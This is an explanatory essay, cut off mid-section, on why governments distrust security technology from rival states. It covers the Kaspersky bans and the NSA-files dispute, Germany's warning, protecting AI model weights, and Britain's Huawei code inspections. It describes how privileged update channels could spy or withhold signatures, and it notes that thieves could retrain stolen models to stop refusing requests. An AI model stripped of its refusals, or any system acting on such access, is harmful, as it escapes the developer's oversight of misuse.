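# Distrust of security technology supplied by a rival state, from Kaspersky to Nvidia's chips

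## Why a security product gives its supplier power over the user

A security product is software or equipment that protects a computer, a network or a secret against intruders. Examples include antivirus programs, firewalls, cipher machines and the protective circuits inside some computer chips. Most buyers consider the price and how many attacks the product stops, but governments also consider where the supplier comes from. In 2024 the United States banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company, and Chinese authorities have since said they suspect hidden access in chips from the American company Nvidia. Such suspicions have sometimes been right. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm whose cipher machines other governments bought to keep their messages private.

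The same distrust now stands in the way of rival states that might want to work together to protect the most capable AI models from theft. The routine work of an antivirus program helps explain why this distrust is so hard to overcome.

### Why protection needs access

To catch a malicious file before it does damage, an antivirus program reads files as they arrive, compares them with a list of signatures (patterns that mark known malicious code), watches what other programs are doing, and stops any whose behavior resembles an attack. An ordinary program can do very little of this. A word processor, for example, doesn't need to read a web browser's memory, so the operating system prevents it from doing so.

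Security companies have therefore put part of their software in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls access to hardware, processes and memory, as Harrison explains in an article for the British computing institute BCS. According to the security company Trend Micro, code that runs there can watch system events, intercept data in transit and block an action before it happens. Permission to read and change nearly everything on a machine in this way is called privileged access.

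Sophos, one supplier, has published a list of the kernel drivers (add-on pieces of kernel code) that its product installs on Windows. Two deal with files. They record what each program does, block ransomware and stop an intruder from switching the product off. Two more inspect network traffic as it passes. Every driver on the list has a legitimate purpose but would also be useful to a spy.

How much of this access is necessary is debatable. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in its *Final Determination* (2024) on Kaspersky, wrote that antivirus software "necessarily operates at the kernel level". Microsoft has been working to move antivirus software out of the kernel, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft removes antivirus from Windows kernel* reported that the change was nearing a private preview. The move should prevent some crashes but would do less to reduce distrust,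 because the supplier keeps much of its power if the program still scans the user's files and takes new code from the supplier.

### Seeing, changing and withholding

Access matters more because the supplier's role continues after the sale. Attackers constantly write new malicious code that soon makes an antivirus program outdated, so the supplier stays connected to the program for as long as the customer uses it. That connection gives the supplier three powers.

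A supplier can see a user's data through scanned files and telemetry, the data that a product sends back to its supplier. Suppose an accountant opens a confidential spreadsheet with an odd macro in it. The antivirus program flags the file and uploads a copy for the supplier's analysts to examine. The program has worked as intended, but the supplier now has the spreadsheet. Telemetry can also include a machine's location, its running applications, its user names and some of the websites its owner visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed all of these in Kaspersky's case. The supplier decides what counts as suspicious and can revise the criteria daily. Nothing technical stops it from adding a criterion that selects documents for their interesting content rather than for signs of a virus.

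Even without touching a customer's files, a supplier knows which programs and versions each machine runs, and its researchers often hear of new weaknesses before the public does. It could combine this information into a list of computers that someone could break into, and pass that list on. The Bureau of Industry and Security stressed that the supplier would not have to send malicious code through its own product.

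The power to change comes from the update channel, through which a supplier sends new code or data to a product already in use. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed around 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Harrison. The customers had made no mistake; their machines accepted the update because the product is designed to accept updates. A malicious supplier could use the same channel more carefully, sending a harmful update to one ministry and the normal one to everyone else.

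A supplier's power to withhold updates gets less attention. Suppose a new strain of ransomware appears on a Monday. The supplier ships the signature that day to every customer except one hospital group, which receives it on Friday. For four days the group's computers are open to an attack that the supplier knows how to stop, while the security program shows no problem. An investigator who later searched those computers would find no malicious code from the supplier, because it never sent any, and the delay could pass for a slow server. The Bureau of Industry and Security included late or missing signatures among its reasons for the ban. It is hard to think of an inspection that would catch them, since an inspector can only examine what has arrived.

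### Backdoors and ordinary flaws

Public argument about rival suppliers is mostly about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a product that bypass its normal protections. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines the term more strictly. Under its definition, someone puts the backdoor there on purpose, the maker knows about it but the user does not, and it weakens the security the user thinks he has. It needs a source of input, a trigger, a payload that the trigger sets off, and a privileged state that the attacker reaches. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes a three-part test of intent, consent and access.

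An antivirus customer has agreed to the update channel, so the channel is not a backdoor by Zdziarski's test. It can still do nearly everything a backdoor could. Even a correct finding that a security product contains no backdoor therefore does not reduce the supplier's three powers.

Code alone may not show whether a security weakness is deliberate. For example, a router's program might set aside room for a 64-character password but never check that the password fits. An attacker who types a much longer one may be able to overwrite the neighbouring memory and take over the router. The code would be the same whether a programmer forgot the check or an intelligence service asked him to leave it out. The code-hosting company GitHub calls a planted weakness of this sort a "bugdoor" in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), and warns that a good backdoor "can be indistinguishable from a normal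 programming mistake".

Thomas and Francillon compare four versions of a system: the one the developer intended, the one that actually runs, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart. A backdoor exists, at least in part, in the developer's version and the running one, but not in the one the user expects. Studying the running version is not enough to prove a backdoor, because the analyst also has to show what the developer intended. That requires other evidence, such as a log of who changed which line of code and when. Thomas and Francillon call the question of intent "social or political" in many cases and leave those cases aside.

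Some backdoors can be recognized as deliberate. A secret master password written into a program is hard to explain as a mistake, and Thomas and Francillon argue that the makers of many backdoors found so far have no believable excuse. But these backdoors are crude, and a state with good programmers would presumably plant a bug that could pass for an accident.

Two competent teams can examine the same firmware and disagree about whether it contains a backdoor. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a fact sheet on the firmware of a Chinese patient monitor that connected to a fixed internet address and sent patient data there. The security company Claroty also studied the firmware, and its *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concluded that this was "most likely not a hidden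 backdoor". Claroty relied mainly on the monitor's manuals, in which the maker and its resellers had printed the address and told hospitals to assign it to a server on their own internal network, according to the security firm Radiflow.

Claroty's reading is more convincing, because makers who hide a spying tool don't usually publish its address in the manual. The manual is evidence that the maker was open about the address, but it doesn't prove why the address was there. If a hospital hadn't read that page, its data could go to the outside address whatever the maker's motives.

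Better tools will be of limited help in finding backdoors. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on a program that searches for backdoors automatically, describes earlier research on the problem as "rather scarce". AI has since made weaknesses much quicker to find. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote of a "disruptive upgrade" in this respect. But finding more weaknesses does not show which ones were planted. Because all large programs have bugs, a thorough search may well make a suspected supplier look worse.

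### Two standards for judging a supplier

If inspection rarely settles what a supplier intends, a government needs another way to decide whom to trust. It can require proof of misconduct, and act only once someone shows that the supplier has spied or helped a spy. Or it can apply a jurisdiction test, and consider which government can compel the supplier, even if the supplier has never done anything wrong. Kaspersky relied on the misconduct standard when it told the Commerce Department that the proposed ban lacked a sufficient factual basis, but the department applied the jurisdiction test in its response.

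The best argument for requiring proof before a ban is that every company answers to some government, so banning a supplier for that alone treats honest and dishonest suppliers alike. Suppliers then gain nothing by behaving well, and a government that wants to protect its own industry has an excuse. Customers can also lose out if the foreign product stopped attacks better than its replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not dismiss that possibility, but it held that the quality of Kaspersky's protection was irrelevant because the risk lay in how Russia might use the product.

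Evidence of spying tends to turn up after the files have been taken, and it may never amount to more than a suspicious bug. A clean record is also weak evidence of future conduct, because a supplier that has been honest for twenty years can receive a secret order tomorrow and carry it out with the next update. The Bureau found that Russian law obliges companies to cooperate with the country's security service, the FSB, and Kaspersky did not dispute that the obligation applied to it. The company's internal rules on data did not reassure the department, since its managers could rewrite them "at will".

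For a product with a live update channel, the jurisdiction test seems a better guide to risk than the supplier's record, because past updates are weak evidence about future ones. But the test doesn't establish guilt, and a ban based on it should not count as evidence that the supplier spied. The worry arises when a state can compel a supplier that also has privileged access to users' systems. Russia can compel its pencil makers too, but this raises no such worry because pencils don't send data back or receive updates.

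A supplier cannot pass this test by pointing to a spotless record, because nobody has accused it of behaving badly. It can only try to change which government can give it orders, or how much it could do if ordered. Suppliers have tried to do this by offering to open their source code, move servers abroad or let outsiders check each update, with very mixed results.

### What model weights are and who would steal them

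Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money, data and computing power, but anyone who copies the resulting files can run the model on suitable chips. In its 2024 study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

People normally use a leading model by sending requests to its developer's computers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it and close the account. A thief who has the model's weights can run it with nobody watching, and can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests.

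Criminals would want a stolen model for money, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful for extortion and theft. The main fear about terrorists is that they would use one to make weapons. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, told VentureBeat that people might misuse stolen models to develop biological weapons. States also want to catch up with rivals. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were systematically copying American models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation does not involve taking the weights, but a company that goes to such lengths to imitate a model would presumably want the original.

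These thieves differ greatly in skill. The RAND study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and set out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND researchers have since extended the scale to cover research know-how. In that version, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), level 3 adds meaningful protection against organised cybercrime, while levels 4 and 5 might be out of reach without a government's help. They regard weights as easier to guard than know-how, because a developer can gather them on a few secured servers. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, stood at or just below level 3 in December 2026, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters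 could not verify that report, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

Rival states will not agree about theft by states, since each may hope to steal models itself. They could agree about theft by criminals and terrorists, because a gang with a stolen American model could attack a Chinese power company as easily as an American one. Chen's article is a sign that Beijing sees part of this danger. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure, though Martin notes that he did not accuse anyone of having used them against China. Stolen copies of such models would be a greater risk, because the companies restrict their use and thieves would not.

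The United States and China each have a reason to want the other's AI model weights to be safe from criminal gangs, and one of them may well know a defence that the other lacks. But if it shared that defence, the recipient would have to install a rival's security product on the servers it most wants to protect. Building the protection into the chips that run the model does not solve this problem, because the chipmaker is also a supplier.

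## Kaspersky antivirus software and the United States ban

Kaspersky was founded in 1997, and its antivirus software runs on computers around the world. The United States ordered the software removed from federal computers in 2017 and banned its sale to Americans in general in 2024. Neither decision rested on public proof that the company had spied for Russia. The closest thing to proof involves one home computer in the Baltimore area, and the United States and Kaspersky have never agreed on what happened to the files on it.

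### The NSA files on a home computer

In October 2017 American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to obtain secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. In the Wall Street Journal's version, an NSA contractor had taken highly classified material home and put it on his own computer, where Kaspersky's antivirus program detected it. When the hackers saw what the program had detected, they targeted the computer and stole a large amount of data. The Washington Post wrote that the contractor belonged to the NSA's elite hacking team and was helping to develop new tools. The New York Times reported that Israeli hackers had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and found evidence of the Russian operation, according to The Intercept's *NSA Worker's Software Piracy May Have Exposed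 Him To Russian Spies*.

The company gave a more innocent explanation. In March 2014 its researchers had found a suspicious driver on a machine in the Middle East that didn't seem to come from any group of attackers they knew. They wrote signatures to find similar malware and got matches on customers' computers in more than 40 countries. Kaspersky named the makers of this malware the Equation Group, which press reports and some researchers have linked to the NSA.

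One of those signatures then produced many detections in a short period on a single American computer, according to Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Between September and November 2014 the program detected 37 unique files and 218 objects there. The owner had switched on the Kaspersky Security Network, a cloud service that collects suspicious files from customers, so the program uploaded what it found. One upload was a compressed archive in which an analyst found malware, what looked like its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. He told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it kept only the malware files and later required its analysts to delete any classified material they come across.

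The investigators also found that the same computer was infected with Mokes, a backdoor program that criminals could buy on Russian forums. It came in a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that the user installed on 4 October 2014. Kaspersky says the user must have turned off its antivirus, which would have blocked the installation. Mokes could have let outsiders into the machine, and someone with an apparently Chinese name and address had registered its control servers at the time. The company also counted 121 other alerts unrelated to the Equation Group. These findings favor Kaspersky because they mean many others could have stolen the NSA's files without its help, but they don't show that any of them did.

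Both accounts say that a man who worked on NSA hacking tools took some of them home, his antivirus program recognised them, and secret material went to Kaspersky. The company's investigators felt confident that this was the incident behind the Journal's story. They date it to 2014, while the Journal dated it to 2015, and think the dates were mixed up before they reached the newspapers. The accounts differ on what happened next. The officials said the files reached Russian government hackers, and the Journal reported that Kaspersky must have known. Kaspersky says it found no sign that the files ever left its network.

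### Why scanning and spying look alike

A virus researcher and a spy in Moscow could write exactly the same signature to find NSA hacking tools on other people's computers, the researcher to protect customers and the spy to learn how the NSA works. On the worker's computer, either search would leave a record that a pattern had matched and that the program had uploaded the file. The four classified documents do little to show which motive was behind the search, because the program uploaded them in the same archive as the malware.

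The customer's machine holds no record of why Kaspersky took the files or whom it showed them to, the two facts that would distinguish research from spying. The deletion is just as ambiguous. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who founded the security firm Rendition Infosec, told The Intercept that any company would rush to delete files with American classification markings. But a company that had already passed on a copy would also have good reason to delete the original. Williams wanted Kaspersky to release logs showing when it uploaded the archive and when it deleted it. He said that if the logs checked out, they would clear the company of wrongdoing in taking the files, and the American government would have to prove the rest. The company's later report describes the deletion but gives no date for it.

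Rob Graham, founder of Errata Security, proposed a better test, which was to put documents with top-secret markings but no malware on a computer and watch whether Kaspersky's program copied them. An antivirus program has no reason to take such a file. The NSA seems to have tried something similar. The Journal reported that "controlled experiments" on a monitored computer had convinced the agency that the software was searching for secrets. Kaspersky said that in 2015 it had noticed several computers that looked like decoys, and that it had taken only suspicious programs from them. The two sides may be describing the same experiment, but neither has made the data public.

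Graham also suggested taking the signatures apart to see what they looked for. Kaspersky says that it searched its database and found no signature for known classification markings, but did find one from 2015 that looked for words such as "secret" and "pass" together with common document types. The company said its analysts had been studying TeamSpy, spying malware that searched for files with "secret" in their names. A signature for catching TeamSpy would contain the malware's search terms, and this one also required the name of the folder where TeamSpy hid its files. An intelligence officer who saw only the list of words on an analyst's screen could easily have mistaken the signature for a search for secret documents.

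The company's story is plausible, and most of it is what an antivirus program should do when it finds new malware. The serious gap is that Russian intelligence could have obtained the files even if Kaspersky is telling the truth as it knows it. If the New York Times was right, Israeli hackers were inside Kaspersky's network the same year the archive arrived there, and Russian hackers might have got in too. For a government choosing antivirus software, it makes little difference whether the supplier colluded or was careless.

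### The 2017 ban and the courts

The first American measure came in September 2017, a few weeks before the newspaper reports, when the Department of Homeland Security directed federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products from their systems. It was concerned that the Russian government could exploit the access the products gave. That December, Congress included a ban in the annual defence act. According to the law firm Venable (2018), the ban went further than the directive because it covered all of Kaspersky's products, including hardware and services, and dropped the exceptions for military and intelligence systems.

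Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the act. It complained that the department should have let it respond before issuing the directive, SecurityWeek reported. In its complaint about the act, Kaspersky argued that Congress had passed a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. It also pointed out that Homeland Security's own officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

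Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both suits in May 2018. She dismissed the suit over the directive because winning it would not repair the harm to Kaspersky, since the act would still bar federal agencies from using its products. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the department had enough evidence when it issued the directive.

Kaspersky appealed and lost again later that year. The appeals court held that the act was meant to prevent harm and did not punish anyone, according to Justia's summary of *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Kaspersky was not the only possible weakness in the government's defences, but Congress had ample evidence that it was the most urgent potential threat. In an opinion quoted by Courthouse News, Judge David Tatel wrote of a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised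 federal systems, which is a much lower standard than proof of spying. He compared the act to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere".

The comparison to a customer leaving a supplier works well for 2017, when the government was deciding what to run on its own machines. Tatel noted that Congress had left Kaspersky free to deal with other clients. The comparison fits the 2024 ban badly, because that ban also affected private customers who liked the software and had not decided to leave.

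### The Commerce Department's three grounds

The wider ban took nearly three years to prepare. The Department of Justice referred the matter to the Commerce Department in August 2021. Commerce sent Kaspersky a subpoena in May 2022, met the company twice that year, and gave it an initial decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and a list of proposed safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its Final Determination in June 2024 and gave three grounds for the decision.

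The Bureau's first argument was that Kaspersky is subject to Russian jurisdiction. The American subsidiary is a Massachusetts corporation owned by a British one, but the Bureau found that the British parent had its headquarters in Moscow, that a Russian company owned the rights to the software, and that much of the design work took place in Russia. Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner, lives there too. The Bureau cited an expert report on Russian law, which said that the FSB might be able to make a company under Russian jurisdiction install FSB equipment for extracting information from computers. Kaspersky offered to change how it ran and staffed its American business. The Bureau answered that employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have access to the same systems, so the FSB could give its order to one of them.

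The Bureau also objected to Kaspersky's access to customers' data. Kaspersky said that its employees in Russia could see only statistics and data that nobody could tie to a particular person. The Bureau didn't believe this, citing the company's licence agreements, which list device identifiers, registration details and location among the things the software collects. One service for finding lost devices can also operate the camera. The Bureau reasoned that such details could identify someone when combined. It also worried that engineers could deliberately write weaknesses into the program to get around the company's privacy rules, and that Kaspersky could change the software on one person's device to send that person's data to Russia. Some customers would not know they were exposed, because other companies build Kaspersky's code into products sold under their own names.

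The last ground for the ban was that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold updates. The company listed its safeguards against malicious code entering its products. The Bureau replied that these would not stop a supplier from telling Russian hackers which machines were vulnerable, and that neither the existing safeguards nor the new proposals addressed signatures withheld on purpose.

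All of this describes what Russia could do. The published text gives no example of an attack carried out through Kaspersky's software, and the Bureau did not think it needed one. The Bureau also treated how well the software protected users as irrelevant.

It is hard to see what Kaspersky could have offered instead. The Bureau complained that none of the technical proposals on data access was "completely effective". No antivirus supplier could meet that standard with a product that still scans files and takes updates, and American suppliers don't have to meet it. All of these suppliers had much the same access, so jurisdiction must have decided the case. China's 2026 move against American and Israeli security software shows that a rival can use the same reasoning. Outsiders can't easily judge how close any of the proposals came, because the detailed replies are in an appendix that the Bureau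 kept confidential to protect business information.

The terms of the ban fit this reading. Kaspersky had to stop making new sales on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates on 29 September. It could still sell Americans its threat reports, training and advice, provided these were purely informational or educational. A customer can read a Kaspersky report about ransomware without running any of the company's code.

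Anyone who still had the program after the September deadline would stop receiving new virus signatures and become steadily easier to attack, which is close to the harm the Bureau feared from Moscow. But the Bureau announced the cutoff three months ahead and applied it to everyone, so users had time to switch to another program.

### Data in Switzerland and code on display

Kaspersky had been trying to answer such doubts since 2017, when it launched what it calls the Global Transparency Initiative. Under the programme, the company moves customers' data out of Russia, lets visitors inspect its source code and pays for outside audits.

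By 2020 the company said it had moved the processing of threat data from Europe, North America and some Asia-Pacific countries to Switzerland. Russian police can't seize the servers in Zurich, but if an engineer in Moscow can access the data remotely, Russian authorities could order him to hand it over. The Bureau knew about the Swiss servers when it decided on the ban.

An outage in October 2026 raised the question of how far Kaspersky had left Russia. Its customer portal, VPN and password manager failed worldwide at about the time that Ukrainian drones struck data centres used by the Russian internet company Yandex. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reports that nobody has officially confirmed a connection and that it is unclear whether Kaspersky's systems still depend on Russian data centres. The timing may be a coincidence, but customers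 had no way to check. Both that article and *Kaspersky's VPN and password manager went dark for days worldwide* (Amir, 2026) report that Kaspersky blamed technical issues. The company said that its antivirus program kept working and that its databases kept receiving updates.

The most useful outside assessment of the programme is the Tyrol Chamber of Commerce's *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security* (2025), which compares 14 security products for businesses. The chamber, an Austrian business association, commissioned it from MCI, a university in Innsbruck, which worked with legal experts and the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives. The chamber and the laboratory have ties, since one of the laboratory's founders also speaks for the chamber's group of IT security experts, but Kaspersky did not commission the work.

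All 14 products were closed source, meaning that customers can't normally read the code. Cisco and Kaspersky advertise centres where business customers can read it, rebuild the program from it to check that the result matches the public release, and look at the rules for detecting threats. Microsoft has similar centres for governments. These are also the three suppliers that regularly publish reports on requests from law enforcement.

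The laboratory then installed each product and recorded what it sent out. Every product sent the Windows username and, when it found a malicious file, the file's name and full location. Check Point's product uploaded a harmless Excel sheet that the testers had downloaded. The testers saw Kaspersky's product send less than many others. For example, they did not see it send any details of the machine's hardware, and it was the only product they did not see send the network card's hardware address. Overall, the study found no deviation between Kaspersky's practices and those of the other suppliers.

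These results are good for Kaspersky, within the limits described in the study. The laboratory could not decrypt some products' traffic, so those products may have sent data that the testers didn't see. The testers also couldn't follow data past the supplier's servers. And they monitored an ordinary test machine, whereas a spy might target only computers of particular interest, such as a ministry's.

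Kaspersky claimed rather more than the study supports. The study does not rank the suppliers and says that a ranking would not be meaningful. Kaspersky did its own count, dividing the findings into 60 categories and putting itself above the industry norm in 18 and at the norm in 39 (Kaspersky, *Calculation methodology for the whitepaper “Protection beyond detection”*). Jochen Michels, the company's head of public affairs for Europe, then told the German authorities that Kaspersky had the best result of all the suppliers examined (Michels, in *Kaspersky-Warnung*).

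Customers may care less about transparency than Kaspersky hopes. In the study's accompanying survey of 60 people, most of them from Austria, respondents rated the importance of effective protection at 4.23 out of 5 and that of suppliers' transparency resources at 3.82, the second-lowest of the twelve scores.

### What reading the source code can establish

Visitors to one of Kaspersky's review centres can look for crude backdoors, see how the program decides which files to upload, and find ordinary bugs, which is useful whatever they think of Russia. Rebuilding the program from its source code also matters, because otherwise Kaspersky could show them clean code and ship something else. The strongest form of this check is a reproducible build, which lets anyone confirm that the source code compiles to exactly the program that was shipped.

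Suppose a reviewer finishes reading Kaspersky's code and is satisfied. The next day the company sends out new signatures, as it does all the time, and one of them makes the program upload any file that mentions a certain weapons project. The code he read has not changed, because it could always upload files that matched a signature. To catch this, he would have to check every new signature before it took effect and know that his computers were getting the same signatures as everyone else's.

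Kaspersky argues that someone would have noticed a questionable signature by now, because one group of employees writes the signatures, another reviews them, and competitors and outside researchers regularly analyze the released ones. This is a decent argument about signatures that go to millions of customers, but a much weaker one about a signature that goes to a single office. It also doesn't help with a signature like the one for the Equation Group, which had a good purpose and still collected secrets. Michels wrote that an audit covering August 2024 to July 2025 found the process for developing and releasing antivirus databases to be secure against tampering. That is reassuring about outsiders and rogue employees, but less so about an order that management itself has to obey.

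Source code review also can't show what happens on the supplier's servers, detect signatures the supplier has withheld, or reliably distinguish a planted bug from an accidental one. Britain dealt with these problems for years while inspecting Huawei's equipment. Reviews are still useful, but each covers only one version of a program, and governments worry mostly about the next version and the people who control it.

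### Germany's warning

Germany took a milder course than the United States. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software on 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The warning, *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (BSI, 2022), rated the risk at level 4, or "high", partly because the program keeps a permanent, encrypted connection to Kaspersky that users can't inspect.

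The BSI warned that a Russian company might attack its customers deliberately, or that the state might force it to. The state might also spy on the company, or use its software as a weapon, without the company knowing, so even a completely honest Kaspersky would be a risk. The BSI advised people to replace the software but did not ban it, and told businesses not to switch it off until they had a replacement in place.

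The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) observed that the BSI gave this advice without proof of a concrete threat from Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky (2022) said the decision was political and not based on a technical assessment. Both points seem fair, but they don't show that the BSI was wrong, because its argument concerned war and Russian pressure and would have applied even if the code were flawless.

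The company challenged the warning in court and lost in summary proceedings, where judges review the merits only briefly. It now has a stronger argument, because a new German law requires the BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. In January 2026 Michels wrote to the BSI's president demanding that the warning be removed. He argued that in nearly four years no incident anywhere had confirmed the BSI's fears. He threatened to claim damages and put the losses of Kaspersky and its partners in the high hundreds of millions.

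Michels also quoted minutes of a BSI leadership meeting in December 2025, which the company had obtained under freedom of information law. One official said that the courts had backed the warning, nothing had changed since, and withdrawing it would raise doubts for no reason. The vice-president agreed that the grounds still held. Michels said the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it, and the BSI's lawyers had pointed out the risk of a lawsuit. This account comes only from the company, which chose the quotations.

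The disagreement is over what counts as an indication of danger. If it means a sign that Kaspersky's software has been misused, four years without one are a strong reason to withdraw the warning. If Russia's power over the company is enough, those years hardly matter, because Russia still has that power. The BSI clearly takes the second view. That view makes sense for security, but it fits poorly with a law under which warnings are supposed to expire, since Kaspersky can do almost nothing to end this one short of leaving Russia.

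The warning was still in force in October 2026, and Australia had by then banned the software from government computers. Kaspersky still operates legally in Europe, however. Michels told the BSI that Spain's national cryptology centre had listed two of its products at a "high" security level. In June 2026 the company's German subsidiary registered with the BSI as an "essential entity" under NIS 2, the European Union's cybersecurity law, and the registration applies across the Union (Kaspersky (2026)). Registration is a legal duty for companies of a certain size in certain sectors and isn't a mark of approval. The BSI now supervises the company while advising people to replace its main product.

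### An American supplier as a security risk

The United States has since applied some of this reasoning to an American company, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic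 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

No foreign government was giving Anthropic orders, so the jurisdiction test can't explain the Pentagon's decision. The Pentagon objected to the control a supplier keeps over its product after delivery, even when the supplier is American and subject to American courts. A Chinese or Russian supplier offering to help protect an American model's weights would have the same control and would also be backed by a rival government.

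## Huawei network equipment and the British evaluation centre

Huawei is a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and internet networks, such as the base stations that mobile phones connect to. Operators have to trust this equipment for much the same reasons that people have to trust antivirus software, though it isn't a security product in the same way. Calls and data pass through the equipment, Huawei writes and updates its software, and a failure could cut off millions of people.

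Britain let its operators buy Huawei's equipment and had a special centre inspect it. For a decade, vetted specialists read the company's source code, and from 2015 the public could read reports on their progress. Kaspersky's review centres offer visitors far less. The British arrangement is the fullest known attempt to make a distrusted supplier's product safe by inspection. Britain still ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks, although the inspectors had never reported finding a backdoor.

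### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and paid for it, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, led the appointment of senior managers. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the final decision on which products the staff examined.

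The Oversight Board was set up in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. GCHQ could overrule the other members, but the board agreed the annual reports unanimously. Because Huawei's executives endorsed the reports' harsh criticism of the company, it is hard to dismiss that criticism as the work of a hostile government.

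Huawei paid the centre's staff, which raised obvious concerns about their independence. Every year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, paid by the British government, checked whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre. It found mostly minor problems. In 2020, for example, Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre had requested, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC, not the auditors, judged the technical work, and it repeatedly called the centre's analysts world-class.

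The inspectors either took apart a single product or studied an operator's whole network of Huawei equipment. They aimed to cover every product that mattered to national security at least once every two years. When they found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was nationally significant, they could withhold the full details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves. They did this in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

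### Matching the source code to the shipped program

A base station runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code. The British inspectors had to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary in the network to know that they were reading the right code. With a reproducible build, the right code would produce an identical file.

Checking that a binary was built from the inspected source code is difficult because many compilers don't produce the same file twice. One may write the time of day into the binary, and another may arrange the instructions differently depending on a setting on the programmer's computer. When the two files differ, the inspector has to work out whether the difference is a backdoor or something harmless, such as a timestamp. The British centre accepted a slightly weaker standard, which it called binary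 equivalence, that allowed the files to differ as long as someone could easily explain why.

The centre first tried this in 2011 but couldn't do it because Huawei had not sent it all the code. A team at headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it a year later. The Board reported that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. Huawei may have had an innocent reason, since a supplier could well think that inspectors need only the features their country uses. But the centre's inspectors, who were better informed about Huawei's products than any others, had worked from incomplete source code for about six years.

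Huawei's engineers and the centre then worked on four pilot products, and by early 2018 they could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

The inspectors traced the trouble to how Huawei built its software, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The virtual machines used for building were cluttered with source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Many of the tools were long out of date, and some gave different results from the same code. The centre couldn't easily recreate these conditions in Banbury. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign the whole process instead of fixing products one at a time.

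By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, which the Board considered real progress. But each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a result of Huawei's normal process. Huawei also kept many versions of each product. The four British operators were running five versions of its 5G base station between them, and matching one version did not verify the other four.

Even full binary equivalence would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code. The Board warned that equivalence did not guarantee good engineering or security, and the code turned out to be poor.

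### What the inspectors found in the code

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. It also compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station software, the second of which was supposed to include the company's improvements. The Board published some of the details.

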